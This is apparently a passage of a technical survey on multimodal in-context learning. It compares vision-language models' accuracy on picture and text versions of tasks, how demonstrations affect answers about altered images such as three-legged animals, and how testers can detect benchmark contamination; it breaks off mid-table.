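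Across all 38 tasks, the gap between text and images ranged from 12 points for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to 29 for Gemma 4 31B, with a mean of 20. Every model also did worse on images than on text when given two, four or eight demonstrations.

The gap between words and pictures can grow or shrink with more demonstrations, depending on the model. Between two and 16 demonstrations, Gemma 4 31B rose from 37.5% to 68.3% in words but only from 26.3% to 38.9% in pictures, so its gap grew from 11 points to 29. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose from 4.7% to 37.2% in pictures, and its gap shrank from 26 points to 12.

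The small gap on the relation tasks doesn't show that the models handle images well. On seven of the ten tasks, they scored close to 50%, the guessing rate, in nearly every case, whether they got words or pictures. In six of these, the model must say whether two neighbouring shapes in a row of seven match, and in the other, whether a row has an even or odd length. A gap near zero can mean that a model does well on both versions or badly on both, so a tester should always report the two scores along with the gap.

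For 17 of the 38 tasks, including those on neighbouring shapes, the published results cover only one rendering of the text and one of the pictures, instead of four of each. Those tasks make up nearly half of the overall averages.

### Four prompts for the same query

The gap between picture and word scores alone doesn't show where the models lose points. Xue and colleagues therefore took five tasks with large gaps and gave each query in four kinds of prompt. The tasks were to find the most frequent of 11 shapes, merge neighbouring duplicates in a row of seven, reverse a row of seven, rotate a row of seven left by two places, and return the second of five shapes. They ran GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 100 queries per task, with the models' reasoning mode turned off.

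| Prompt | GPT-5.4, text (%) | GPT-5.4, images (%) | Qwen3.5, text (%) | Qwen3.5, images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and query only | 100.0 | 81.0 | 97.6 | 45.4 |
| Rule, 16 inputs without answers, query | 100.0 | 65.8 | 97.0 | 54.6 |
| Rule, 16 inputs with answers, query | 100.0 | 93.2 | 97.8 | 70.4 |
| 16 inputs with answers, query, no rule | 67.8 | 59.4 | 64.8 | 38.2 |

Even when GPT-5.4 is told the rule and sees only the query, it scores 19 points lower with pictures than with names. It performs every operation perfectly on names, so the most likely cause is that it misreads some shapes. Misreading about 4.6% of shapes would be enough to explain its 72% accuracy at reversing seven-shape pictures, since 0.954⁷ ≈ 0.72.

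Adding 16 more rows without answers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by another 15 points in pictures but did not lower it in words. The model already has the rule without these rows, so the extra pictures themselves cause the loss. The loss was largest on rotation, where accuracy fell from 83% to 38%, and on reversal, where it fell from 72% to 52%. On "second of five" accuracy rose slightly, from 90% to 93%. Qwen3.5 did nine points better on average with the extra pictures, so they don't lower accuracy for every model.

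Putting the answers back raises GPT-5.4 from 65.8% to 93.2%, well above its score with the query alone, even though the prompt already states the rule. Xue and colleagues suggest that the answers link each row to its result, confirm the rule, or both. The answer to a reversal also names every shape in the picture, so 16 such answers may work almost like 16 captions. Accuracy rose by 32 to 57 points on the three tasks whose answers list several shapes, and by only 5 and 7 points on the two whose answers name one. However, those two tasks had little room to improve, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this explanation.

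When the rule is not stated and the model has to work it out from the demonstrations, GPT-5.4's score falls by 32.2 points in words and 33.8 points in pictures, so the drop is about the same in both versions. Qwen3.5's score falls by 33.0 points in words and 32.2 in pictures.

### Why subtracting the gaps misleads

These figures don't seem to divide into separate losses from reading, handling many pictures and finding the rule. GPT-5.4's gap is 19.0 points when it knows the rule and sees only the query, and 8.4 points when it has to find the rule from demonstrations. Subtracting the first gap from the second would put the loss from finding the rule at −10.6 points, as if the rule were easier to find from pictures than from words.

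Two changes produce that number. The labelled demonstrations helped the model with pictures but couldn't help with words, where it already scored 100%. Removing the rule then lowered the text score by a third. The gap shrank mostly because of this drop in the text score.

The last two prompts in the table allow a cleaner comparison because they differ only in whether they state the rule. The average gap grows from 6.8 to 8.4 points between them, but the change varies widely by task. The gap grows by 14 points on the most frequent shape, 7 on the second of five and 6 on merging duplicates, and shrinks by 8 on reversal and 11 on rotation.

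Division isn't safer, because the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a model answers correctly only when it both finds the rule and carries it out, and that the two succeed independently. Dividing GPT-5.4's score without the rule by its score with the rule and labelled demonstrations then gives its rate of finding the rule, which is 68% in words and 64% in pictures. But if the tester uses the query-only prompt to measure how well the model carries out the rule, the rate for pictures becomes 59.4 / 81.0, or 73%, and pictures look better than words.

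Thinking can even reverse the gap, so that a model does better on images than on text. With thinking on and no stated rule, GPT-5.4 scored 98.6% on images and 70.8% on text, a gap of −27.8 points. On merging duplicates, its text score fell from 99% without thinking to 52% with it. A one-sentence hint to learn the task from the demonstrations raised the text average to 100%. The low text scores therefore probably came from misinterpreting what the unexplained list of words was for, and evidently not from being worse at reading words than pictures.

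### When the version in words fails too

GPT-5.4 scored 20% on the picture version of "second of five", which is the score expected from guessing among the five shapes at random. It did little better in words, at 27%, although it applied the rule well once a prompt stated it. The seven-point gap is little more than one standard error on 100 queries, so it is almost no evidence about vision.

The demonstrations contained enough information to identify the position. The rows avoid repeated shapes that would make it ambiguous, so if the first example is "rhombus, oval, triangle, square, hexagon" with the answer "oval", only the second position fits. GPT-5.4 may not have considered positions when it had to answer immediately.

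Gemma 4 31B scored almost the same on the picture version, 23.4%, but for a different reason. It scored 99.6% in words, so it could find this rule. It could also read the rows fairly well. From pictures, it identified the first shape correctly 98.9% of the time and the last 99.5%, and it counted the shapes in a row correctly 93.8% of the time. It probably had trouble locating the inner positions of a row, or matching answers to positions across 16 pictures. A prompt that states the rule would help to decide between these two explanations, but Xue and colleagues ran those prompts only on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

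A tester who had only the picture scores would see two models near 20% and might recommend the same fix for both.

### Recovering the lost accuracy

Another way to locate a failure is to supply what might be missing and see whether the score recovers. On the same five tasks, with 16 demonstrations and no stated rule, Xue and colleagues tried three aids:

- a hint telling the model to learn the task from the demonstrations, without revealing the rule
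- thinking before the answer
- a true caption after every picture, listing its shapes in order

The table shows accuracy on images for every combination.

| Aids | GPT-5.4 (%) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 38.2 |
| Hint | 73.6 | 34.2 |
| Thinking | 98.6 | 26.6 |
| Captions | 74.2 | 61.8 |
| Hint and thinking | 99.0 | 61.8 |
| Hint and captions | 83.8 | 72.4 |
| Thinking and captions | 99.8 | 80.8 |
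| All three | 100.0 | 97.0 |

When GPT-5.4 had time to reason, it could do what it had failed to do with the pictures, and captions then added almost nothing.

Qwen3.5 needed all three aids. Thinking alone lowered its score by 11.6 points and the hint alone lowered it by 4, yet together they raised it by 23.6. The effect of thinking on this model therefore depends on what else is in the prompt. It is −11.6 points with nothing else, +27.6 after the hint and +24.6 after the hint and the captions. A tester who adds aids one at a time, in a single order, will report only one of these numbers as the effect of thinking.

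When Qwen3.5 has the hint and uses thinking, captions add 35 points to its score, which suggests that most of its remaining difficulty was identifying the shapes in the pictures. The four-prompt test supports this, since the model scored only 45.4% when given the rule and a single picture, and 56.8% with thinking. But a captioned picture is in effect the text version with a picture attached, so the 97% score shows that the model can do the task in words while pictures are present, not that it has learned to read the pictures. Users also don't usually have an accurate caption for every image.

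The experiment covers two models, five tasks, one selection of demonstrations and one rendering in each version. The researchers chose the tasks because their gaps were large, so the recovery may not extend to rules that the models also failed to find in words, such as comparing neighbouring shapes. Clean shapes in a row are also among the easiest pictures to caption, and Xue and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for natural images and cluttered scenes.

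### Building a rule and carrying it to the query

In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (ACL, July 2026), Yu Wang and Sharon Li looked for the failure inside the model. They presented each item of their odd-one-out task both as a picture and as a sentence. The table gives accuracy with zero and with four demonstrations.

| Model | Text, none (%) | Text, four (%) | Images, none (%) | Images, four (%) |
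|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8 | 88.4 | 45.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0 | 80.5 | 43.6 | 76.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49.4 | 91.4 | 44.6 | 72.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0 | 89.7 | 48.0 | 78.8 |

Half the queries call for a colour and half for a shape, so a model that always names the colour scores 50%. Without demonstrations, the models score at or below that level in both versions. With four demonstrations, the gap is 4 points for the larger Qwen model and 25 for the smaller one.

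Wang and Li sorted the errors into two kinds. In some, the model named a shape when the demonstrations called for a colour, or the reverse. In others, it chose the right feature but the wrong object. Both kinds were more common with pictures.

They then separated two stages. The model first builds a task mapping, their term for the link from question to answer that it forms from the demonstrations, and then transfers that mapping to the query. To study the first stage, they measured the attention from the answer in each demonstration to different parts of its picture. In the middle layers this attention focused on the correct object, even in episodes where the final answer was wrong, so the models seemed able to build the mapping.

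Transfer looked worse, because the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer, gave almost no attention to the demonstrations' answers or to the relevant objects in those middle layers. It attended to them only in later layers, after attention within the demonstrations had become less focused. The researchers saw the same sequence on 50 photograph questions they annotated by hand. In the middle layers, attention to the correct region was typically three to nine times as high as attention elsewhere, and it then faded.

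Wang and Li then tried to repair the transfer. Their method, mapping-guided inference, works on each prompt separately:

1. Find the layer where the demonstration answers focus most sharply on their pictures.
2. In each of those pictures, mark the image tokens that receive more than 1.5 times the average attention.
3. In later layers, multiply the query's attention to the marked tokens by 2 (by 6 for questions about photographs), then rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.

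The gains ranged from 0 to 1.1 points over 16 comparisons. On operator induction, each of the four models improved by about 0.3 points, or one more correct answer out of 290. On the odd-one-out task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 69.1% to 70.2%, but the researchers had tuned the method's settings on that task and model. Most of the other settings they tried changed the number of correct answers by at most one.

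Wang and Li take the improvement as evidence that failed transfer causes the gap, but it is too small for that because the same model's gap is 25 points. Transfer may still be the bottleneck, since doubling some attention weights may just be a poor way to repair it. The experiment also lacks a control in which the prompt states the rule. Asking outright for the colour of the odd object would have shown how many of the errors were plain misreadings of the query.

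Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Make LVLMs Focus*, tried to correct attention more broadly. They compared two older models on questions with three demonstrations, using only sequences that one model answered correctly and the other got wrong. When a model was right, its attention in the earliest layers overlapped more with the relevant objects, and from about the tenth layer more information flowed from the relevant demonstration to the answer. Demonstrations placed earlier in the prompt did worse on both measures. Their method, CAMA, strengthens attention to the image tokens that best match each demonstration's text, then favours the demonstrations most similar to the query, with an extra boost for early ones. It needs no training. With eight demonstrations, it raised accuracy by about three points on average over four models and seven benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks contain questions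 that can be answered from the query alone, so the gain may not come from learning from the demonstrations. *Enhancing Multimodal In-Context Learning via Inductive-Deductive Reasoning* (2026) reports the opposite bias, in which attention collapses onto the first demonstration picture. If both findings are right, the bias depends on the model, and a boost for early demonstrations could make some models worse.

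### Matched versions of natural pictures

A photograph has no obvious text version, unlike a row of shapes. Li and colleagues, who had models state the rule before answering, needed captions that kept whatever the rule depended on. They had a multimodal model write several captions for each picture and kept only those that another language model judged to cover every annotated detail relevant to the rule. A language model then worked through the episodes in words, and the researchers used its successful reasoning to train a small multimodal model.

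With two to six demonstrations, the trained three-billion-parameter model averaged 93.1% on operator induction and 76.0% on clock math, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which is the same size, averaged 74.8% and 43.6%. The training material included arithmetic rules on rendered expressions, so the operator result partly reflects practice on similar rules. The clock result is more convincing because the researchers describe no training rule that does arithmetic with the numbers on a clock face, although the general picture questions they also used may include some about clocks. This result suggests that models lose some accuracy on pictures because of how they were trained.

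*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on ordinary knowledge questions, which have no hidden rule to find. The researchers took 1,516 items from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and replaced words such as "cards" or "gas tank" with generated pictures. All 42 models did worse with the pictures, by 19.6 points on average. The losses ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B, an older open-weight model. The average loss is close to the mean of 20 in the hidden-rule tests, but the tasks are quite different and the similarity is a coincidence.

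Models trained to reason lost 10.1 points on average, while the others lost 25.5. On three models without such training, prompting with step-by-step instructions or demonstrations did not reliably reduce the gap, and the step-by-step instructions widened it by about three points for Qwen3-VL-4B.

Two controls from this study are worth copying. To test whether the extra image tokens caused the gap, the researchers restored the words and added blank white pictures of the same size. Accuracy stayed within one point of the text score. To test whether passing input through the vision encoder caused it, they replaced each word with an image of the printed word. The gap was then much smaller, so most of the loss came from difficulty recognising what the natural pictures showed.

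Some of that loss may come from unclear pictures. Two people who tried to match a sample of 213 pictures to the intended concepts, choosing from four options, succeeded on 92% and 89%. An average question has between four and five pictures, so if people's misreadings were independent, about four questions in ten would include at least one picture that a person would misidentify. The filtering should have removed many of the worst cases, since Hua and colleagues kept only questions that a model could still answer after captions replaced the pictures. But the filter also kept only questions that the same model answered correctly in words, which favours the text version. Repeating the filtering with a different model left the ranking of the nine tested models unchanged, which suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on which model does the filtering, but any such filter would still favour the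 text version.

### Stronger models from late 2026

The strongest model in the hidden-rule tests is a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4. For newer models, the best available comparison comes from chemistry. *ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gave models competition-level problems, without demonstrations, using either the real figures or text descriptions written by the benchmark's designers. The score is the share of marking points earned. In the last column, the model answered one part of a problem at a time and received the correct result of the previous part. The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.

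| Model | Figures (%) | Descriptions (%) | Gap, whole problem | Gap, one part at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8 | 61.5 | 7.7 | −3.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.5 | 46.5 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.8 | 33.4 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 29.3 | 36.0 | 6.7 | 7.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 27.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 27.3 | 26.2 | −1.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.2 | 29.8 | 6.5 | 6.1 |

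These gaps are far smaller than the average of 20 points in the other two studies, and three models did slightly better on the whole problem when given figures. This doesn't prove that newer models read pictures better, because a benchmark on which most models earn about a third of the marks leaves less room for a large gap, and the chemistry is often the harder part of the problem.

With descriptions, Claude Opus 5 scored about the same on whole problems (61.5%) as it did when given one part at a time (61.7%). With figures, its score rose from 53.8% on whole problems to 64.9% on one part at a time. It therefore had difficulty with figures only when it had to handle a whole problem at once. Similarly, GPT-5.4 read a picture of shapes better when it came alone than when it followed 16 others.

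The descriptions may not match the figures closely enough to support finer conclusions. Guo and colleagues also paired each model with an image reader, a separate model that turns figures into text on request. GLM-5.2, which ran only on text, scored 23.5% with the designers' descriptions and 52.0% with the reader. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 25.0% to 36.7%. The descriptions therefore probably left out details that the problems required. Claude Opus 5 fell from 61.5% to 46.2% with the reader, so the reader must also have lost or garbled details that the designers had included. Anyone who writes a text version of a complex figure should first check that a strong model or a person can solve the problem from the text alone.

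## Testing demonstrations against what the model already expects

A model can interpret a picture correctly and still answer from what it learned in training, such as that peacocks have two legs or that stop signs are octagons. Researchers call such an expectation a training prior. On ordinary pictures it causes no errors, because the expected answer is also the correct one. To tell whether an answer comes from the picture or the prior, a tester changes a single feature, for instance by giving the peacock a third leg or making the stop sign a diamond, and asks the same question about both versions.

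Such pairs also help show what demonstrations do. If demonstrations only teach the model how to word its answer, accuracy should rise about equally on ordinary and altered pictures. If they lead the model to answer from the picture, accuracy should rise mainly on the altered ones.

### How often models give the expected answer

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on altered animals, logos, flags, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. The models answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones they averaged 17%, and about 76% of their answers were what a person would expect without looking. They did worst on three-legged birds and five-legged mammals, getting 2% right, while people who saw each of those animals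 for two seconds got 94% right. GPT-5, released later, scored 31% across the seven topics.

These failures don't seem to come from the vision encoder. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's output in a small LLaVA-OneVision model told four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time. The complete model scored 50%, because it answered "four" for nearly every animal. The classifier may have relied partly on traces of the editing that added the fifth leg, but the encoder's output probably did contain information about the extra leg.

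The bias persists in newer models. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures that differ in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. On altered pictures, the models gave the usual number 39% of the time and another wrong number 11% of the time. Missing parts misled the models more than extra ones did.

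When Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some pictures were altered and that they should count only what they saw, accuracy on altered pictures rose by just 4.3 points. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) used prompts that first mentioned the usual state of affairs. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on original pictures and 46.7% on altered ones. Cropped and enlarged views of the altered part improved the commercial models' scores but had weak or harmful effects on several open-weight models.

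### Ordinary and altered pictures with the same demonstrations

Wang and colleagues used this contrast to study demonstrations. Their main test has 1,160 pictures, 650 ordinary and 510 altered, in five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, saying which way an object faces, and saying where one object is relative to another. Each task has a fixed list of possible answers.

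An image generator made the edits, so a model might react to the generator's style rather than to the extra leg. The researchers therefore made the ordinary pictures with the same generator. Two people labelled every picture without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers kept a picture only if both chose that answer and found the image clear. Of 936 altered candidates, 510 passed.

The balanced demonstrations mixed ordinary and altered pictures where possible, so a model couldn't do well just by learning to give an unusual answer every time. With 16 demonstrations instead of none, Qwen3-VL 235B, the largest model in the test, gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. Qwen3-VL 32B gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. Both models gained more on altered pictures than on ordinary ones in each of the five tasks.

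The researchers also compared five families of open-weight models at roughly 30 billion parameters and reported overall gains of 9.7 to 30.3 points, but their scores for the separate tasks don't always give the same gains. The last column of the table averages those task scores, weighted by the number of pictures.

| Model | No demonstrations (%) | Sixteen (%) | Reported gain | Gain from task scores |
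|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.9 | 79.6 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.2 | 86.6 | 11.5 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 49.1 | 64.7 | 15.5 | 2.3 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 52.4 | 70.6 | 18.3 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.1 | 74.5 | 30.3 | 19.6 |

For the last three models, the overall scores without demonstrations are 13 to 15 points lower than the task scores imply, which inflates the gains from demonstrations. Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 clearly improved, though Qwen3.5 probably improved by less than its overall scores suggest. The gains of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 may be as small as two or three points.

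In counting tasks, a model's expectations can persist despite demonstrations. Without demonstrations, those same three models all scored 30.0% on counting legs, which suggests that they gave the usual number for every animal. Sixteen demonstrations raised Qwen3.5 to 46.6%, but InternVL3.5 only to 30.6% and Qwen2.5-VL to 31.0%.

Object direction gives the least convincing evidence of the five tasks. All the ordinary pictures show objects facing front, back, left or right, and all the altered ones show them facing up or down. Demonstrations might help just by showing that "up" and "down" are sometimes correct, even though the prompt already lists them. The 235B model's largest gain on altered pictures, 39.8 points, was on this task. It gained between 12.3 and 29.4 points on the other four, so the main finding doesn't depend on object direction.

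### Choosing between ways of answering

Wang and colleagues explain the results by supposing that a model has several ways of answering a question and that demonstrations change which one it uses. Let x* be the query, y* its answer, S the demonstrations and m a way of answering, such as recalling the usual number of legs or counting the visible ones. Then

p(y* | x*, S) = Σ_m p(y* | x*, m) · p(m | x*, S)

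The first factor is the chance that a given way of answering produces y*. The second is the weight the model puts on that way after seeing the demonstrations. Since S appears only in the second factor, the formula assumes that demonstrations don't make the model better at counting.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it counts a peacock's legs, and answers "two" when it doesn't count. It counts in 10% of cases without demonstrations and in 80% with them. Demonstrations then raise its accuracy on three-legged peacocks from 9% to 72%, but lower its accuracy on ordinary peacocks from 99% to 92%, because counting is less reliable than recalling the usual number. If its counts were right only 30% of the time, the same shift would raise its accuracy on three-legged peacocks only from 3% to 24%.

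Experiments with recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, support the idea that a model can have two ways of answering available at once, from the picture and from what it already expects. According to *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), the same model can name the colour in the picture under one prompt and the object's usual colour under another. The analysis covers only pictures for which the model did both, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

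### Whether a ceiling explains the contrast

A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that models already do well on ordinary pictures, so they have less room to improve on them. Qwen3-VL 32B began at 86.9% on ordinary pictures and 60.9% on altered ones, so it could gain about 13 points on the first and 39 on the second.

Demonstrations raised the model's accuracy on altered pictures by 15.1 points, which removed about 39% of its errors there. If they had removed the same share of errors on ordinary pictures, accuracy on those would have risen by about five points, and the difference between the two gains would have been 10 points instead of the 16.7 that the researchers observed. So limited room for improvement on ordinary pictures could account for more than half of the contrast in this model, but not all of it, and it can't explain why accuracy on those pictures fell slightly.

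The remainder is easier to see in the colour task. With 16 demonstrations, the 32B model's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 96.7% on animals with altered colours, such as a pink raven, and fell from 91.7% to 87.9% on ordinary ones, so it ended up more accurate on the altered animals. A ceiling effect can hide a gain but can't cause a loss, whereas the mixture formula allows for both.

The ceiling matters more for the 235B model. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was already close to the maximum, so a gain of 2.9 points could have removed a large share of its remaining errors. Its results alone would be weak evidence that demonstrations affect ordinary and altered pictures differently, but they are still good evidence that demonstrations improve its answers on altered ones.

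### What the demonstrations have to contain

Wang and colleagues then changed the demonstrations and tested Qwen3-VL 32B on leg counting again. They used 16 demonstrations each time and always took the model's most probable next token.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1 |
| Animals with leg counts | 54.4 |
| Plain shapes with counts | 43.5 |
| Animals with leg counts, but no questions anywhere in the prompt | 38.9 |
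| Animals with their colours | 34.6 |
| Blank images with leg counts | 28.4 |
| Traffic signs with their shapes | 25.2 |

Demonstrations with blank images lowered accuracy below the score without demonstrations, so neither the answer format nor the longer prompt explains the gain. Demonstrations with plain shapes produced about half the gain. Colour demonstrations produced very little of it, although they also showed animals that looked different from what the model would expect. The demonstrations therefore seem to help by prompting the model to count what is in the picture, not by reminding it to look carefully in general.

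Demonstrations also helped when the prompt reinforced the wrong answer. Adding a sentence such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before the question lowered zero-shot accuracy from 33.0% to 28.9%, but 16 demonstrations still raised it by 22 points, about the same gain as without the sentence.

### Attention and masking

Wang and colleagues decoded the image tokens inside the model into the words they most resembled, to see how demonstrations might change the answer. Tokens that decoded to "peacock", which they called prior cues, supported the expected answer, and tokens that decoded to "leg", which they called grounding cues, supported the correct one.

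As the researchers increased the number of demonstrations from zero to 16, attention per token fell for prior cues and rose for grounding cues in all four models they examined. This fits their explanation, but the shift can't be enough on its own to improve accuracy substantially, because it also occurred in Qwen3-VL 4B, whose accuracy on altered animals in the colour task rose by only 0.3 points.

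In a second, more direct test of the cause, the researchers used no demonstrations and blocked the model's attention to prior cues while it wrote its answer. As a control, they blocked attention to the same number of other image tokens, chosen at random.

| Model and task | No change (%) | Random tokens blocked (%) | Prior cues blocked (%) | Sixteen demonstrations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B, counting | 32.1 | 28.2 | 46.3 | 54.4 |
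| Qwen3-VL 32B, colour | 80.3 | 83.8 | 95.3 | 92.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, counting | 40.9 | 36.5 | 58.8 | 73.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B, colour | 82.5 | 82.5 | 91.7 | 92.8 |

Blocking prior cues worked better than blocking random tokens on all five tasks in both models, which is good evidence that recognising the animal causes some of the errors. The opposite intervention also supports this: when the 32B model had 16 demonstrations but couldn't attend to the grounding cues, its counting score dropped from 54.4% to 24.3%.

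Neither result proves that demonstrations work by suppressing the same tokens, since two different changes can produce similar scores. On counting, demonstrations helped considerably more than blocking did, so they probably do something else as well. Blocking isn't a practical remedy, because someone has to specify in advance which object is misleading the model.

### Where demonstrations stop helping

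Shuffling the answers in the demonstrations misleads large Qwen3-VL models but barely affects small ones. With 32 shuffled demonstrations, the 235B model's accuracy on plain shapes fell from 81.1% to 57.5%, while the 2B model's fell by only 0.3 points. The large model was misled because it was using the pairings, as a model must to benefit from correct ones. Even correct demonstrations lowered the 8B model's accuracy on altered pictures by 11.5 points in the direction task.

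Demonstrations don't make a weak skill reliable. Wang and colleagues drew 450 pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, so the model had no familiar animal to base a wrong count on. Sixteen demonstrations helped at some counts but not at others, and the model did worse at 10 and 15 than it did with no demonstrations. On pictures of altered animals, demonstrations also helped less with four and five legs than with lower counts.

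The researchers also report that accuracy at counting on ordinary animals fell by 7.0 points in the 32B model and 6.3 in the 235B model. The mixture formula predicts such a loss if the model counts less accurately than it recalls. But other figures from the same study cast doubt on the fall. The 32B model's scores on all 200 counting pictures and on the 110 altered ones imply that its accuracy on the 90 ordinary ones rose from about 68% to 76%. The loss in the colour task is better supported, because the figures for the two kinds of picture agree with the total.

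The 32B model's counting score also had a standard deviation of 14.6 points across the ten sets of demonstrations, so testing with only one poor set might have shown no improvement.

### A disagreement over two demonstrations

Vo and colleagues had already tested demonstrations on altered animals, using one example with four legs and one with five, and concluded that demonstrations don't help. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 0.2% to 1.8%, and some of its replies questioned whether the labels were right. Wang and colleagues blame such results on too few demonstrations and too little variety in the answers. That is plausible, but they tested only open-weight models, so their data don't show whether o4-mini would be more likely to accept 16 labels than two.

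In the same experiment, GPT-4.1's score rose from 9.5% to 25.3% with the two demonstrations, and to 60.8% when the prompt also described the labels as verified and hinted that the animal had an unusual number of legs. These gains are not clear evidence that the model counted legs, because every query showed an altered animal and 68 of the 91 animals had five legs. A model that copied "five" from the demonstration would have scored 75% without counting. Mixing in ordinary animals, as Wang and colleagues did, exposes that shortcut.

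Their design lacks a control that asks how many legs are visible in the picture, with and without demonstrations. This would help because demonstrations may work partly by showing that the question is about the picture and not the species. The warning in *CounterCount* had a small effect, and Vo and colleagues found a gain of only 1.9 points when they told models to rely on the image, which suggests that clearer wording wouldn't replace the demonstrations. The comparison is indirect, though, because those experiments used different models and pictures.

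### Is bringing out an existing ability generalisation?

These gains count as in-context learning under the broad definition but not the strict one, and the results don't settle which definition is better. They do make it harder to treat a low score without demonstrations as proof that a model lacks an ability. Qwen3-VL 32B could presumably already recognise pink, so its 70.0% score on altered animals understated its visual ability.

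The 70.0% score is still the right one for someone who uploads a picture and asks a question. A model that names colours correctly only when they match its expectations hasn't generalised the skill to unusual animals, even if it can name their colours with help. Testers should report both scores and say which prompt produced each.

The gain from demonstrations involves some narrow generalisation. Examples of counting plain shapes improved the counting of legs, so the model carried over an approach from one kind of picture to another. But the model already had the skill, and demonstrations of colours or traffic signs brought almost no benefit. Clock math, by contrast, requires the model to work out a new rule, and the reversed answers that Xu and colleagues used contradict both the picture and what the model expects.

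## Checking whether the model has met the task before

Clock math tests rule learning only if the model hasn't already been trained on it. Developers seldom publish their training data, so outside testers have to infer from a model's behaviour what it was trained on.

### Three kinds of earlier exposure

Training data can overlap with a test in three ways, and each inflates a different claim.

| What the training data contained | Example for clock math | Claim it inflates |
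|---|---|---|
| The test items | The same clock pictures with their answers | That the model can do the task at all |
| The same task with other items | Other clocks, labelled with the product of their two numbers | That the model worked out the rule from the demonstrations |
| The episode format | Prompts with solved picture puzzles and a query, under other rules | That the model would learn equally well from examples in any layout |

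Leaked items raise accuracy but can make the gain from demonstrations look smaller than it is. If a model has memorised a fraction c of the items and would score a on the rest, its accuracy is c + (1 − c)a. Suppose it has memorised a quarter of the items and would score 20% on the rest without demonstrations and 60% with them. Its measured accuracy is then 40% without demonstrations and 70% with them, a gain of 30 points instead of 40.

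Exposure to the task during training weakens the claim that the model learned it from the demonstrations. A model that has seen thousands of clocks labelled with products needs the demonstrations only to recognise the multiplication rule, which a tester may mistake for learning the task. Practice with the format is harder to call cheating because it may make a model better at using examples, but the model may do worse when a user lays them out differently.

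Developers can search their own data for such overlaps. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on open models from Nvidia, includes a prompt for a language model to compare a training sample with a benchmark question. The prompt distinguishes direct copies, answer leakage (solving the training problem yields the benchmark's answer), method leakage (the same method solves both) and samples that share only a topic or format. It classes method leakage as contamination, but not a shared format. That is reasonable for a mathematics benchmark, but someone studying in-context learning also needs to know how many episodes the model was trained on.

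### Why "dax" is no longer new

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues used "dax" and "blicket" as invented names in 2021, borrowing them from research on how children learn words. Papers, code and datasets have since repeated phrases such as "this is a dax", so a recent model may treat "dax" as a stock name for an unfamiliar object and recognise the task. It still can't know from training which object the word stands for if the tester assigns the names at random in each episode.

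Fixed pairs of images and invented names are more exposed to contamination. VL-ICL Bench used "slation" for lions, and a model trained on the published files could memorise that pair. The tester can easily check for this by showing the model a lion without demonstrations and asking for the animal's name. A model that answers "slation" was almost certainly trained on the benchmark.

A program can generate new names for every episode. With 20 consonants and five vowels, there are 20 × 5 × 20 × 5 × 20 = 200,000 five-letter strings that start with a consonant and alternate consonants and vowels. The model then cannot recall a name from training, but it may still have practised attaching arbitrary words to pictures.

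### Answering without the image

If a model answers a picture question correctly without the picture, the answer must come from the wording, general knowledge, guessing or memory. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers first asked models 200 questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and others confidently described the missing pictures in more than 60% of cases, a behaviour the researchers call a mirage.

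They then ran four commercial models on six public benchmarks, with and without the images. The mirage score is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Scores ranged from 60% to 99% across the benchmarks, with the medical ones towards the top.

The ratio exaggerates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no benchmark, a model that scores 70% with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 50/70, or 71%. Asadi and colleagues also published separate counts for three of the benchmarks, which give lower ratios for one model. The table shows accuracy without images, calculated from those counts.

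| Benchmark | Model | With images (%) | Without images (%) | Ratio (%) | With images, filtered items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 | 15.4 |
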